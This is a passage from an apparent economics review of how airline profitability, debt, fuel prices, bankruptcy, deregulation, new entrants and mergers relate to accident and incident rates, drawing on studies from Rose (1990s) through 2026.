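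Another bias works in the opposite direction. An airline that cuts maintenance or training increases its profit now and its accident risk later, so high margins could come before accidents. Groff (2008) similarly notes in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, a research report for the US National Transportation Safety Board, that higher costs reduce profit but may improve safety if the money goes on more rigorous training or maintenance. If many of the profitable years in Rose's data resulted from such cuts, the estimate understates the harm done by a real shortage of money.

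Rose's data could not show why profit might affect safety, because explanations based on limited liability, reputation with customers and costly borrowing fit the results about equally well. Rose suggested studying safety spending directly and checking whether other aspects of airline quality also varied with profit.

### Small and large airlines

Rose next divided the airlines by their average number of departures. The six large airlines were American, Delta, Eastern, Trans World, United and USAir. The small group included the Alaskan and Hawaiian airlines and several companies that entered scheduled interstate service after deregulation, such as Midway and New York Air. The table converts Rose's coefficients into the change in accidents or reported incidents associated with a profit margin five percentage points higher. The "within airlines" columns come from the within-firm comparison.

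| Average departures a year | Airlines | Accidents, basic model | Accidents, within airlines | Reported incidents, within airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: under 75,000 | 15 | −11% | −13% | −19% |
| Medium: 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −4% | −9% | −13% |
| Large: over 225,000 | 6 | 0% | −3% | +4% |

In all three comparisons, the effect shrinks as airlines get larger, but in the accident data this pattern is only suggestive. None of the three figures from the basic model is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Rose could not rule out that profit had the same effect in all three size groups. The within-airline estimates are clearer for small and medium airlines, but the effect for large airlines could still be zero.

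The incident data, which covered 26 airlines over 1981–86, gave much stronger evidence of a difference. A profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium ones, depending on which other financial measures Rose included. At large airlines, it was associated with about 1 percent more.

Differences in reporting could explain the result for large airlines. If an airline reports a smaller share of its incidents when money is short, it will appear safer at those times than it is. Higher profits could then coincide with more reported incidents even if they made flying safer. At small and medium airlines, the same bias would hide part of any safety benefit from higher profits, so Rose thought it unlikely to have created the link between higher profits and fewer incidents there. But Rose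 had no data on how airlines decided what to report and could not separate changes in reporting from changes in safety.

Other financial measures gave less consistent results. Rose tested interest coverage, which compares earnings with interest payments, and working capital, which is short-term assets minus short-term debts as a share of total assets. Medium airlines reported fewer incidents when either measure was higher. Small airlines reported more incidents when either was higher, which Rose found difficult to interpret. If a shortage of cash explained the link with profit, small airlines with more working capital should have had fewer incidents.

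Rose suggested several reasons why profit might affect safety less at large airlines. They may find it easier to borrow or have larger reserves, so one bad year need not affect maintenance. Because large airlines fly so much, outsiders can also judge their safety more accurately, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Groff adds that FAA scrutiny of failing airlines may weaken the link between profit and safety, and that preventing such a link is arguably a central purpose of FAA oversight.

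The airlines that Rose called small were still among the larger companies in the industry. Commuter airlines, which flew smaller aircraft, did not publish reliable financial data. Rose argued in a 1991 review that they might be even more sensitive to financial pressure, but the evidence was anecdotal. In 1972 the National Transportation Safety Board suggested that the finances of air taxi and commuter companies were "very closely related" to their level of safety.

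### Implications for deregulation and inspection

Rose's estimate suggests that any effect of deregulation on accidents through profits would have been small for the average airline. If deregulation had lowered every airline's margin by three percentage points, the basic estimate implies that there would have been about 3 percent more accidents. In Rose's 1987 data, the industry's accident rate fell by about 6.4 percent in a typical year, so the lower margins would have cancelled out about half a year of improvement. The effect would have been larger at small airlines. The estimate cannot settle how deregulation affected safety, partly because it does not measure how much deregulation changed profits.

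Rose suggested that the FAA might do more good by directing extra inspections to small and medium airlines if their safety effort responds most to changes in profit.

### Later studies of margins and credit ratings

William Evans tested the link between profit margins and accident rates in 1989, using data on 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987. Rose reports that his estimate of the effect of profit was nearly identical to her own but less precise. This only partly confirms her result, because Evans's data covered many of the same years. Evans also used the current year's margin, so part of the link could reflect accidents reducing profits.

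Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, extended the data to 2002. They too found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents, especially among smaller regional airlines. This is the clearest later support for a stronger link at smaller airlines. But their study is not an independent test either, because their data began in 1955 and included all of Rose's years.

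Bond ratings are another measure of financial health. A rating reflects a judgement about whether a company will be able to repay its debts, so it is more forward-looking than last year's profit. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, found that a rating one full letter grade better was associated with a 10 percent lower probability of a mishap (an accident or incident). Groff notes that only the largest airlines issue bonds, so the finding suggests that finances can matter for safety at large airlines too, even though Rose found no clear effect of margins there. One possible reason is that a large airline can borrow to get through a single bad year but not through a lasting loss of creditworthiness. The result still has the weakness of any measure that includes incidents.

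Reviewers disagree about what a 1997 study of Canadian airlines by Georges Dionne and colleagues found. According to Groff, it found that higher profits went with more accidents at small airlines, which would contradict Rose. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) reports that it found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines, with a stronger link at small ones. The 2024 paper also describes two US studies from 2013 that found no direct link between accidents and current finances. One, by Wang and colleagues, measured financial health with a score designed to predict bankruptcy. The other, by Madsen, found that accidents were related to whether profits were above or below the airline's target.

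International studies mostly support a link between profit and safety. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020), in *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry*, studied 110 airlines in 26 countries over 1990–2009 and found that the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. Airlines that spent more on maintaining and overhauling their aircraft also had fewer accidents, whereas Rose's simple comparison in 1987 found the opposite. Results for debt and for cash and other liquid assets were less consistent. Safety was also better in countries with stronger law enforcement and stricter regulation. Airlines may also find it easier to make a profit in such countries, so comparisons between countries may exaggerate the effect of profit on safety.

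*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* reports a similar link for 372 airlines in 70 countries over 1990–2016. Its evidence overlaps with that of Fardnia and colleagues, since most of the years they studied fall within this period. Both studies' main findings are averages across airlines, so they do not show whether the link is weaker for larger airlines.

### A contrary result from 1991–2018

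Pérez-Granja and colleagues present the most serious challenge to Rose's result. They used quarterly data on 94 US passenger airlines from 1991 to 2018, covering about 450 accidents. Like Rose, they used the previous period's profit and compared each airline with its own average. In their Poisson model, the coefficient on profit was +0.970, with a standard error of 0.315, so a margin one percentage point higher was associated with about 1 percent more accidents. The coefficient is almost exactly the size of Rose's basic estimate but has the opposite sign.

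The authors argue that the Poisson model misleads because airlines have no accidents in the great majority of quarters. Their preferred model, called a zero-inflated model, assumes that each quarter is one of two kinds. In one kind the airline cannot have an accident. In the other it may have none, one or several. If F is the probability that a quarter is of the accident-free kind, and λ is the average number of accidents in the other kind, then

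expected accidents = (1 − F) × λ

Higher profit increased both F and λ. The paper concludes that profitable airlines are less likely to have an accident, but more likely to have several in the same quarter if they have any.

These two effects change expected accidents in opposite directions. With the published coefficients, a small rise in margin changes the total in proportion to 2.7 − 10.8F, so it reduces accidents only when F is above about 25 percent. An airline that is likely to have an accident-free quarter becomes safer as its margin rises, but one that flies so much that F is low does not. This would fit a link that fades with size, though the authors did not test that directly. The division into two kinds of quarter is also artificial, because every flight carries some risk. Only 8 percent of the quarters with an accident had more than one, so there is little evidence about what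 makes accidents cluster.

Several features of the data and model could also have affected the Poisson result. Rose's model assumes that doubling an airline's flights doubles its expected accidents, but in the 2024 estimates, doubling flights raised expected accidents by only about 25 percent. If airlines earn more when they are expanding, the estimated effect of profit may include some accidents that came from extra flying. A lag of one quarter may be too short for a lack of money to affect safety, but long enough for maintenance cuts to have raised the previous quarter's profit. The data include a quarter in which one airline's profit was about 50 times its costs, which suggests either an error or a company that was hardly flying.

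These weaknesses make it hard to conclude that profit causes accidents. But they don't show that Rose's finding still holds, and the link may have weakened or changed since the 1980s. Pérez-Granja and colleagues analyzed less and more serious events separately. They found that profit had no clear effect on the number of incidents, but that higher profit was associated with fewer deaths. The result for deaths used data from only 11 airlines.

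The 2024 study also found that both accidents and incidents varied more than a Poisson model allows, which makes the model's estimates look more precise than they are. Rose had tested for this excess variation in accidents and found none. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) also found none in yearly accident counts from airlines in 70 countries. Rose's very small standard errors for incidents are therefore more doubtful than those for accidents.

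### Using profit to identify dangerous airlines

Even if Rose's average effect is right, it is too small to identify which airline will crash. For an airline with 300,000 departures a year, a profit margin one standard deviation lower would add only about one accident every 15 years. Groff concludes that profitability alone is not a useful indicator of safety risk, and that credit ratings have been little use to inspectors. The FAA once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers", but found that it could not defend the ratings.

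Groff wrote the report after a seaplane flown by a small operator, Chalk's Ocean Airways, crashed in 2005, killing all 20 people on board. A wing broke off because the company had not properly repaired fatigue cracks. Under FAA guidance, the company's finances and staff turnover should have led to closer surveillance, but the FAA did not change its inspection plan. There were also more direct warnings. Chalk's had cancelled several flights for maintenance, and the FAA's maintenance inspector had not acted on repeated signs of trouble with the aircraft that crashed.

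## How airlines act when they miss financial targets or near bankruptcy

Research on missed targets, debt and the threat of failure suggests that managers respond differently depending on how serious the financial trouble is. Managers of an airline just short of a goal may cut corners, while those who fear for their airline's survival may spend more on safety. Most studies of profit margins don't allow for this difference, because they assume that each extra point of margin changes the accident rate by the same percentage, whether an airline is thriving or close to collapse.

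### Accidents near the profit target

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. In a 2013 paper, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its own target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that profit was above or below the target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. The data covered 915 accidents, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart striking a plane. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

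Airlines rarely publish their targets, so researchers have to infer them. Madsen based the target on the airline's own recent performance. A common way to do this is to update the target each year:

new target = w × last year's profit + (1 − w) × last year's target

Suppose an airline aimed for a margin of 6 percent last year and earned 4 percent. If w is 0.5, its new target is 5 percent, and a margin of 4.5 percent this year falls short. If w is 0.9, the new target is 4.2 percent, and the same margin beats it. Researchers can also use rivals' profits as the benchmark. *A Comparison of Alternative Measures of Organizational Aspirations* (Bromiley and Harris, 2014) compared three models of how firms set targets, using six measures of performance. The "10 percent" in Madsen's result is also ambiguous. For an airline with a target of 5 percent, it could mean a margin of 15 percent (ten points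 higher) or 5.5 percent (a tenth higher).

According to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), Madsen drew on the behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers treat a target as the line between success and failure rather than simply trying to earn as much as possible. An airline that is $1 million short can close the gap by postponing some training or non-urgent repairs, and will probably notice no harm that year. Such savings would not close a $100 million gap, and an airline $100 million ahead of its target does not need them. Madsen thought it more likely that people unknowingly take risks to reach a goal than that managers consciously decide to cut safety.

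The theory is less clear about firms far below their targets. *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry* (Audia and Greve, 2006) noted that most of the evidence that such firms become cautious came from firms close to failure, so it was unclear whether firms with poor but survivable results would do the same. How far an airline is from its target doesn't reliably show how close it is to bankruptcy. A rich airline can miss an ambitious target by a wide margin, and a failing airline can hit its target because its expectations have fallen along with its profits.

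Later papers give conflicting accounts of Madsen's result. Pérez-Granja and colleagues report that he found more accidents below the profit target and fewer above it, which would mean that safety improves steadily with profit. Stamolampros reports that accidents peaked near the target. Madsen also described a peak to his university, so that reading is more reliable.

Madsen suggested that regulators concentrate on airlines performing close to their financial goals. He expected the same pattern in other dangerous industries, including nuclear power, but had not examined data from any of them.

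### Replacing aircraft after a crash

*Safe or Profitable?* (Gaba and Greve, 2019) found that less profitable airlines replaced aircraft more readily after a crash than more profitable ones did, even though replacing aircraft is expensive. An airline often has to sell the old ones at a discount and pay a premium for new ones. The study combined fleet records from airlines around the world with records of hull losses, which are accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly.

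After a hull loss, airlines with better-than-average safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent if their profits were low and by 29 percent if their profits were high. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft. These figures come from *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, the researchers' own account in INSEAD Knowledge.

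Gaba and Greve argue that when an airline falls short on both profit and safety, its managers fear for its survival and give priority to the goal they think matters more for survival, which in this industry is usually safety. A prosperous airline can better survive a scandal, so it reacts less. This matches the survival model described earlier, in which a firm takes more care when an accident is the main threat to its survival. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell aircraft when media coverage of them was most hostile, so some airlines may have been protecting their reputations as much as their passengers.

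Aircraft sales are an imperfect measure of care, because struggling airlines also sell aircraft to raise cash. Groff describes FAA guidance from 2006 that lists asset sales, deferred spending and the loss of valuable suppliers as three signs of financial trouble. A constant need for cash can't explain why sales rose more at poorer airlines after a crash. But a crash can also drive away customers, and poorer airlines may then have to sell aircraft to replace the lost income.

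Gaba and Greve accept the evidence that airlines' safety records worsen when margins are low. They suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to compensate for cost-cutting elsewhere in the company. If so, an airline could be spending more on its fleet while its maintenance or training gets worse.

### Debt

Debt can strengthen or weaken an airline's reasons to be careful. Owners may take risks because lenders bear part of the loss, as in the earlier example of an airline that cuts maintenance to repay a loan. Economists call this moral hazard. But large debt payments also leave an airline with less money to absorb the cost of a crash, so owners who want to keep the company may take more care.

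*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) studied Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987 and concluded that the effect of debt on safety varies, with moral hazard dominating only at airlines in financial difficulty. More borrowing could therefore make a struggling airline less safe without having that effect on a healthy one. A study that estimated one average effect of debt for all airlines could miss this difference.

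The Canadian study also found that airlines that spent more on maintenance per departure had fewer accidents. Lenders may find it hard to insist on such spending. Stamolampros points out that lenders can monitor investment in physical assets more easily than investment in quality, so debt is more likely to reduce spending on things like training than on aircraft.

### Fuel prices and market volatility

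Stamolampros studied economic conditions that airlines do not control, such as the price of jet fuel. This reduced the risk of mistaking the effects of bad management for those of low profits. The study covered 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at US airlines from June 1990 to December 2014, counted by month for the whole industry.

A 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more accidents. Accidents also rose after increases in short-term interest rates and in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate. The estimates imply about 18 percent more accidents if the VIX doubled. Growth in industrial production had no clear relationship with accidents.

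The fuel effect is surprisingly large. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's operating costs, so a 10 percent rise in fuel prices adds 2 to 3 percent to total costs. Even if an airline could not raise fares, its margin would fall by only about two or three percentage points. Rose's basic estimate implies that this would increase accidents by 2 or 3 percent. But the fuel estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 14 percent, so the two results may be compatible.

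The timing gives more reason for doubt. Fuel prices had a statistically significant effect only after three months, not in the same month or after one or two. Stamolampros argues that airlines need time to adjust, and cites evidence that they take three to six months to change how much they fly. But the season could also explain the result, because fuel prices often rise in spring, about three months before the busy and stormy summer, and the model did not control directly for the time of year.

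Stamolampros then asked whether economic pressure causes accidents through managers' decisions or through stress among staff. The study measured managers' decisions by the number of workplace health and safety violations per government inspection, and staff morale by 2,718 reviews of airlines by their employees on the website Glassdoor. Violations increased after fuel prices and interest rates rose, and employee satisfaction fell after interest rates and market volatility rose.

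The study next estimated how accidents varied with the part of each measure that economic conditions could predict. More violations went with significantly more accidents. Higher satisfaction went with fewer, but this result could easily have been due to chance. Stamolampros concluded that managers' decisions were the more likely explanation.

The violations data covered 286 months and the reviews only 80, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of morale. The test of managers' decisions also assumes that fuel prices and interest rates affect accidents only through whatever the violations measure. This may not be true, since expensive fuel could also lead airlines to carry smaller reserves, which Stamolampros notes would leave pilots with fewer alternative routes. An airline can also break workplace rules in an office or a baggage hall without making its flights more dangerous.

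### Safety during bankruptcy

There is little direct evidence on whether flying becomes more dangerous when an airline is bankrupt. The pollution study described earlier found that violations rose as firms approached bankruptcy and fell after they filed. If airlines behave the same way, the greatest danger may come before the filing, while the airline is still trying to pay its debts. Stamolampros cites a 2013 airline study by Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios to support a model in which firms in financial distress lower quality and hope customers don't notice, but the 2013 study was about product quality and prices in general.

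Changes in regulators' surveillance complicate any comparison of an airline's safety before and after a bankruptcy filing. Dobbs (2005), in *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition*, audited the FAA after four years of record losses at the large network airlines. According to Groff's summary of the audit, few inspectors asked for financial data, and those who did usually waited until the airline had begun to change its operations. When inspectors did increase surveillance because of an airline's finances, they usually did so after an event such as a bankruptcy filing. If safety then improved, the cause could be relief from debt payments or closer inspection. Inspectors did not always learn of a filing promptly, and one took six months to appear in the FAA's database.

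Spirit Airlines, a large US low-cost airline, is the most prominent recent case. In early 2024 a federal court blocked its sale to JetBlue, and Spirit filed for bankruptcy in the following months (Gustinelli, 2025, *Assessing the JetBlue-Spirit Merger Attempt*). *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse*, written by lawyers for Law360, argues that the first reorganisation changed too little about how the airline operated, which may have led to a second bankruptcy. Spirit stopped flying at the start of May 2026, amid rising jet fuel costs (Reuters, 2026, *Spirit Airlines shutdown forces thousands of US employees to reset careers*). In September a judge allowed it to sell its last major group of aircraft, 27 Airbus jets, for about $668 million (Vasile, 2026, *Spirit Cleared to Sell 27 Aircraft for $668 Million*).

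Spirit had too few flights for its accident record to show whether bankruptcy made it less safe. When it closed, it had more than 4,000 US flights scheduled for the first half of May, or roughly 100,000 a year, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down, Leaving Thousands Of Passengers Stranded* (2026). At the average rate in Pérez-Granja and colleagues' data, about two accidents per million departures, an airline of that size would average about one accident every five years. If bankruptcy doubled the risk, the airline would still have about a two-in-three chance of having no accidents in a given year. Fatal accidents are even less informative, since none of the low-cost airlines in the same data had one between 1991 and 2018.

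### Does a straight line still fit?

Madsen thought that a peak in accidents near the target could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Suppose that accidents fall by 0.7 percent for each percentage point an airline's margin is above or below its target. If margins are spread evenly from 5 points below target to 10 points above, a fitted straight line will show about 0.3 percent fewer accidents for each extra point of margin. If margins are spread evenly from 10 points below to 5 points above, the line will show about 0.3 percent more. If they are spread equally on both sides of the target, it will show no link.

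A peak of this size cannot fully explain Rose's basic estimate of about 1 percent fewer accidents per point. Even if every airline were above its target, the straight line would show a drop of only 0.7 percent per point, though that is within Rose's margin of error.

The two results can both be right because Rose compared each airline's profitability with its own long-run average, while Madsen compared it with recent performance. Suppose an airline's margin has averaged 8 percent over twenty years but has recently been about 2 percent. If it earns 2 percent again, it is far below its long-run average but on its recent target, so both results predict more accidents than usual. They conflict if the margin suddenly drops from 8 percent to −10 percent. Rose's result then predicts more accidents, while Madsen's predicts fewer because it has accidents peaking near the recent target. Gaba and Greve's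 study gives some reason to expect extra care in that situation, at least if the airline has also had a crash.

Data from Pérez-Granja and colleagues seem to show a peak too. They divided their observations into four groups by profit margin and calculated the expected number of accidents per airline in each quarter of the year:

| Profit margin | Expected accidents per quarter |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
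| Medium-low | 0.20 |
| Medium-high | 0.21 |
| High | 0.08 |

But these figures do not account for the number of flights. If large airlines tend to have middling margins, they would produce the same pattern by flying more. The groups are also based on the margin, not on how far it was from a target.

Airline size may partly explain why the results differ. If small airlines have fewer reserves, as Rose suggested, they may cut safety spending whenever profits fall. A large airline can miss its financial target without risking collapse, so its managers may be tempted to skimp on safety mainly when they are close to meeting the target. A test for a linear relationship between profits and safety would then show a clear link at small airlines and little or none at large ones. Rose found this pattern, although closer FAA scrutiny of large airlines could also explain it.

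A proper test would include profit margin, distance from target and airline size in the same model, and let the effects of margin and distance vary with size. Madsen's study did part of this and found no link with current profitability itself. That result favours a peaked relationship over a straight-line one for 1990–2007. Rose's data ended in 1986, so the relationship may also have changed between the two periods.

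## Airline safety under deregulation, new entry and mergers

US airlines became safer after deregulation, and the standard statistical tests found no clear sign that competition had slowed the improvement. But these tests are limited because deregulation reached all the large airlines at about the same time, so nobody can observe how safe they would have been in the 1980s under price control. Studies of profit margins avoid this problem because they can compare more profitable airlines with less profitable ones.

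### The case against deregulation

Critics expected deregulation to make flying more dangerous. They argued that price competition would push airlines to cut maintenance and training, new companies would lack experience, small propeller aircraft would replace jets on quieter routes, and busier skies would bring more collisions. John Nance's 1986 book *Blind Trust* made this case to the public. As Savage describes the argument, a head of maintenance finds it hard to resist a request for savings because nobody can quantify the risk that any single cut adds. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, note that critics also pointed to the dramatic fines several airlines had received for safety violations.

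Many pilots shared these fears. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) describes a 1986 survey by the pilots' union in which half of the pilots said deregulation had greatly affected safety. About half thought their aircraft had too many components with overdue maintenance, and one in ten said they often came under pressure to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed. The union was not a neutral source, but pilots at airlines that had lost money in 1980–85 were significantly more likely to think that deregulation had harmed safety.

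The critics' best evidence concerned the government. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, write the level of safety as

S = f(E, B, C)

where E stands for the airlines' economic incentives, B for government surveillance and C for infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changed E directly, and it also created a need for more of B and C. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. An FAA official later admitted that inspectors were so busy certifying new airlines that routine inspections were "mostly left undone". GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, likewise reported in 1987 that the FAA had cut its inspection force as the number of airlines grew.

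Infrastructure also fell behind the growth in air traffic. Flights had increased by 28 percent by the late 1980s, but no major airport had opened since 1973, and the government had still not replaced all the air traffic controllers it fired during a strike in 1981. Reported near collisions per departure were 41 percent higher in 1987 than in 1980, although changes in reporting make that figure doubtful.

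Moses and Savage argue that if too few inspectors had led to more accidents, government planning would have been at fault. The remedy would have been to hire more inspectors, which did not require a return to price control. They also raise the possibility that airlines under price control had provided too much safety, meaning that passengers would have preferred slightly more risk and much cheaper tickets.

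### Accident rates before and after 1978

Moses and Savage found that large airlines had 36 percent fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78, despite fears that deregulation would lead to more accidents. A passenger's risk of dying fell even more, from 1 in 2.5 million domestic jet flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, according to a 1989 study by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that Rose cites.

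Flying had also been getting safer before 1978, so deregulation could have done harm by slowing the improvement. Rose tested for this with data from 1955 to 1990, using an equation of the form

ln(accident rate) = a + b · year + c · D

Here b is the long-run trend. In one version, D is 0 before deregulation and 1 afterwards, so c measures a sudden jump in the accident rate. In another, D counts the years since deregulation, so c measures a change in the speed of improvement. Neither estimate of c was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accident rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the old trend, but Rose could not tell whether the difference was due to chance.

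Savage repeated this kind of test with data up to 1996 and again found no break. But when Savage fitted a trend to 1960–78 alone and extended it forward, the actual accident rate was far above the trend by the 1990s. Accidents per departure fell by 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s but by only 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s, and then rose slightly. If the pace of the 1970s had continued from 1980 to 1996, the rate would have dropped to about a quarter of its 1980 level. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) describes the accident rate as relatively constant over two decades.

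The choice of starting year may explain part of the disagreement between the two tests. Accidents per departure fell by only 0.4 percent a year in the 1950s, so a trend that starts in 1955 is less steep than one that starts in 1960, and the flat years after 1980 differ less from the 1955 trend.

After deregulation in 1978, deaths per passenger-mile kept falling along the earlier trend until 1994–96, when five crashes killed everyone or almost everyone on board. Longer trips account for some of the decline. The average journey grew from 825 to 990 miles, so each mile carried less risk even if each flight was as dangerous as before.

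### Technology and safety rules

The accident rate could have fallen even if competition made flying less safe, because aircraft, air traffic control and FAA rules were changing at the same time. If better technology and stricter rules alone would have cut the rate by 8 percent a year, and competition raised it by 10 percent in total over ten years, the rate would still have fallen by 52 percent instead of 57 percent. An increase of 10 percent would be very hard to detect, because large airlines had only about 24 accidents a year in the mid-1990s and chance alone could easily move the annual count by 20 percent.

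Savage attributes the flat accident rate after 1980 to a pause in technological progress, so it is not evidence that competition did harm. Jets and better air traffic control had produced the large safety gains of the 1960s and 1970s, but in 1996 airlines still relied on the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and controllers used much the same equipment as in 1980. Deregulation would be responsible only if airlines, richer under price controls, would have bought safer aircraft sooner. Savage thinks this unlikely because the existing jets were very successful and falling fuel prices gave airlines little reason to replace them.

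The causes of accidents provide a better test than the overall trend. If airlines were skimping on maintenance, a growing share of accidents should have started with equipment failure. In a 1989 study that Rose reviews, Oster and Zorn found that this share shrank. Between the 1970s and 1979–85, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, while all accidents fell by 54 percent. Accidents that began with pilot error fell at least as fast as the total. However, more reliable engines could have caused the larger drop in equipment-failure accidents even if airlines were cutting maintenance.

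*Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) studied maintenance directly, using engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for significantly longer between major overhauls, but in-flight engine shutdowns did not increase as a result. *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (Kennet, 1994) modelled an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the expected cost of flying on and risking a failure. The model fitted the airlines' behaviour after deregulation but not before.

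A simplified version shows what the time between overhauls can reveal. Let an overhaul cost R and a shutdown cost F, and suppose that an engine can expect a·T² shutdowns in its first T hours after an overhaul, so that the risk grows with wear. The cost per hour is then

R/T + a · F · T

This is lowest when T = √(R/(a·F)), so an airline that considers a shutdown four times as costly will overhaul its engines twice as often. Longer intervals after 1978 could mean that airlines had become less worried about failures, or that they had stopped doing overhauls that were never worth the money. If airlines had only become less worried, shutdowns per hour should have risen. Kennet found no such rise, which makes it more likely that many of the old overhauls had done little for safety, or that engines had improved. The sample was only 42 engines from seven airlines, and an engine shutdown rarely leads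 to an accident.

### New airlines

Barnett and Higgins thought that passengers' risk would have fallen further after 1978 without the new jet airlines. In 1979–86, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 12 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But the figure for the new airlines comes from only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline, so their true accident rate could plausibly have been between one-fifth and three times the observed rate.

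Studies that count all accidents, most of them not fatal, found no such gap. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones over 1982–85 and could not show that the new ones were less safe. They also found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. In a 1989 study, William Evans found that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of comparable established ones. He thought this might reflect closer inspection of newly certified companies.

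New airlines could have fewer accidents overall but more fatal ones if their crews handled emergencies less well. Oster and Zorn found that accidents caused by pilot error were almost four times as frequent at the newer jet airlines as at the large established ones. Rose's earlier data also fit this explanation, since more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, but not clearly fewer accidents in total. The definition of a new airline matters too. Some studies included charter companies that had flown for years before entering scheduled service, and Kanafani and Keeler counted Braniff and Continental as new because they had just emerged from bankruptcy.

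The airlines that entered in the early 1990s had a worse record. Savage compared three groups over 1991–95, with all rates per 100,000 departures:

| Group | Accidents and incidents | Near midair collisions | Pilot deviations from FAA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| Commuter airlines with larger aircraft | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| New jet airlines | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |

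These simple averages don't adjust for where the airlines flew. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) reached a similar conclusion. According to Koenig, GAO found that airlines with five or fewer years of operation had on average more accidents, incidents and FAA enforcement actions than established airlines in 1990–94, yet the FAA had no systematic policy of watching the worst of them more closely. In 1996, a DC-9 belonging to the young airline ValuJet caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami. ValuJet had to suspend operations after reports of maintenance irregularities.

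Even if new airlines were less safe, they flew too little to change the national record much. They made about 145,000 of the large airlines' departures each year in the early 1990s. Savage calculated that if their accident rate were 50 percent higher than that of established airlines, there would be about 1.3 more deaths a year. Few of the new airlines lasted long enough to build up experience. Button, in *Aviation Safety and the Increase in Inter-Airline Operating Agreements*, counts 34 jet airlines that entered the US market between 1978 and 1992, only two of which were still operating by the late 1990s. Most of the rest had merged with established airlines.

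### Commuter airlines

The clearest way deregulation could have raised some passengers' risk was by replacing jets with small commuter aircraft. Jet airlines no longer had to serve unprofitable small towns, and commuter airlines took over many of those routes. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for large jet airlines.

That comparison exaggerates the danger. The 20 largest commuter airlines, which ran most of the replacement services, had a rate of 0.67. Commuter trips also involved fewer take-offs, an average of 1.30 on a sample of 60 routes, compared with 1.59 by jet. Allowing for this, Oster and Zorn estimated 0.87 deaths per million trips on the large commuter airlines and 0.60 on the jets, so the risk on the commuter airlines was about 45 percent higher rather than more than three times as high.

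Commuter flying then became much safer. In 1978, the year of deregulation, the FAA tightened its rules on commuter pilots' qualifications, crew training, maintenance and equipment. The passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half that of 1970–78. As traffic grew, airlines replaced piston engines with more modern turboprops, which powered 23 percent of the commuter fleet in 1978 and 72 percent in 1994. By 1992–96 the death rate was 0.38 per million boardings, compared with 0.26 on the large airlines. The improvement owed much to the stricter safety rules, so it cannot all be credited to deregulation, although the extra traffic that deregulation brought did help to pay for better aircraft.

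An airline's own practices also mattered. Commuter airlines in the Allegheny (later USAir) network matched the jets' safety record over 1970–80, while the commuter industry as a whole did much worse. Rose thought easier routes and better aircraft were unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Savage added up the possible harm from new airlines, financially stressed airlines and the switch to commuter aircraft, and estimated a total of 9 to 12 extra deaths a year. But because flights became cheaper and more frequent, some people flew instead of driving, which is far more dangerous. Savage and Lance Bylow estimated that this prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988. Their estimate depends on a model of how many car journeys flights replaced, and another study estimated about 1,700, which Rose found implausibly large. Even a tenth of Savage and Bylow's estimate, or 20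 to 30 deaths a year, would exceed the extra deaths in the air.

### Mergers and concentration since 2005

GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026) reports that eight airlines merged into four between 2008 and 2013, and that the United States now has fewer major airlines than at any time since 1978. It also found that the average number of airlines carrying at least 5 percent of a route's passengers rose on the most heavily travelled routes, from 3.99 in 2007 to 4.64 in 2024, largely because ultra-low-cost airlines entered. On the least-travelled routes, the average fell from 3.37 in 2007 to 2.88 in 2022. After inflation, average fares were 15 percent lower in 2024 than in 2007.

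The number of companies can therefore be a misleading measure of competition. The figures also end before the shutdown of Spirit, one of the ultra-low-cost airlines that had brought much of the new competition.

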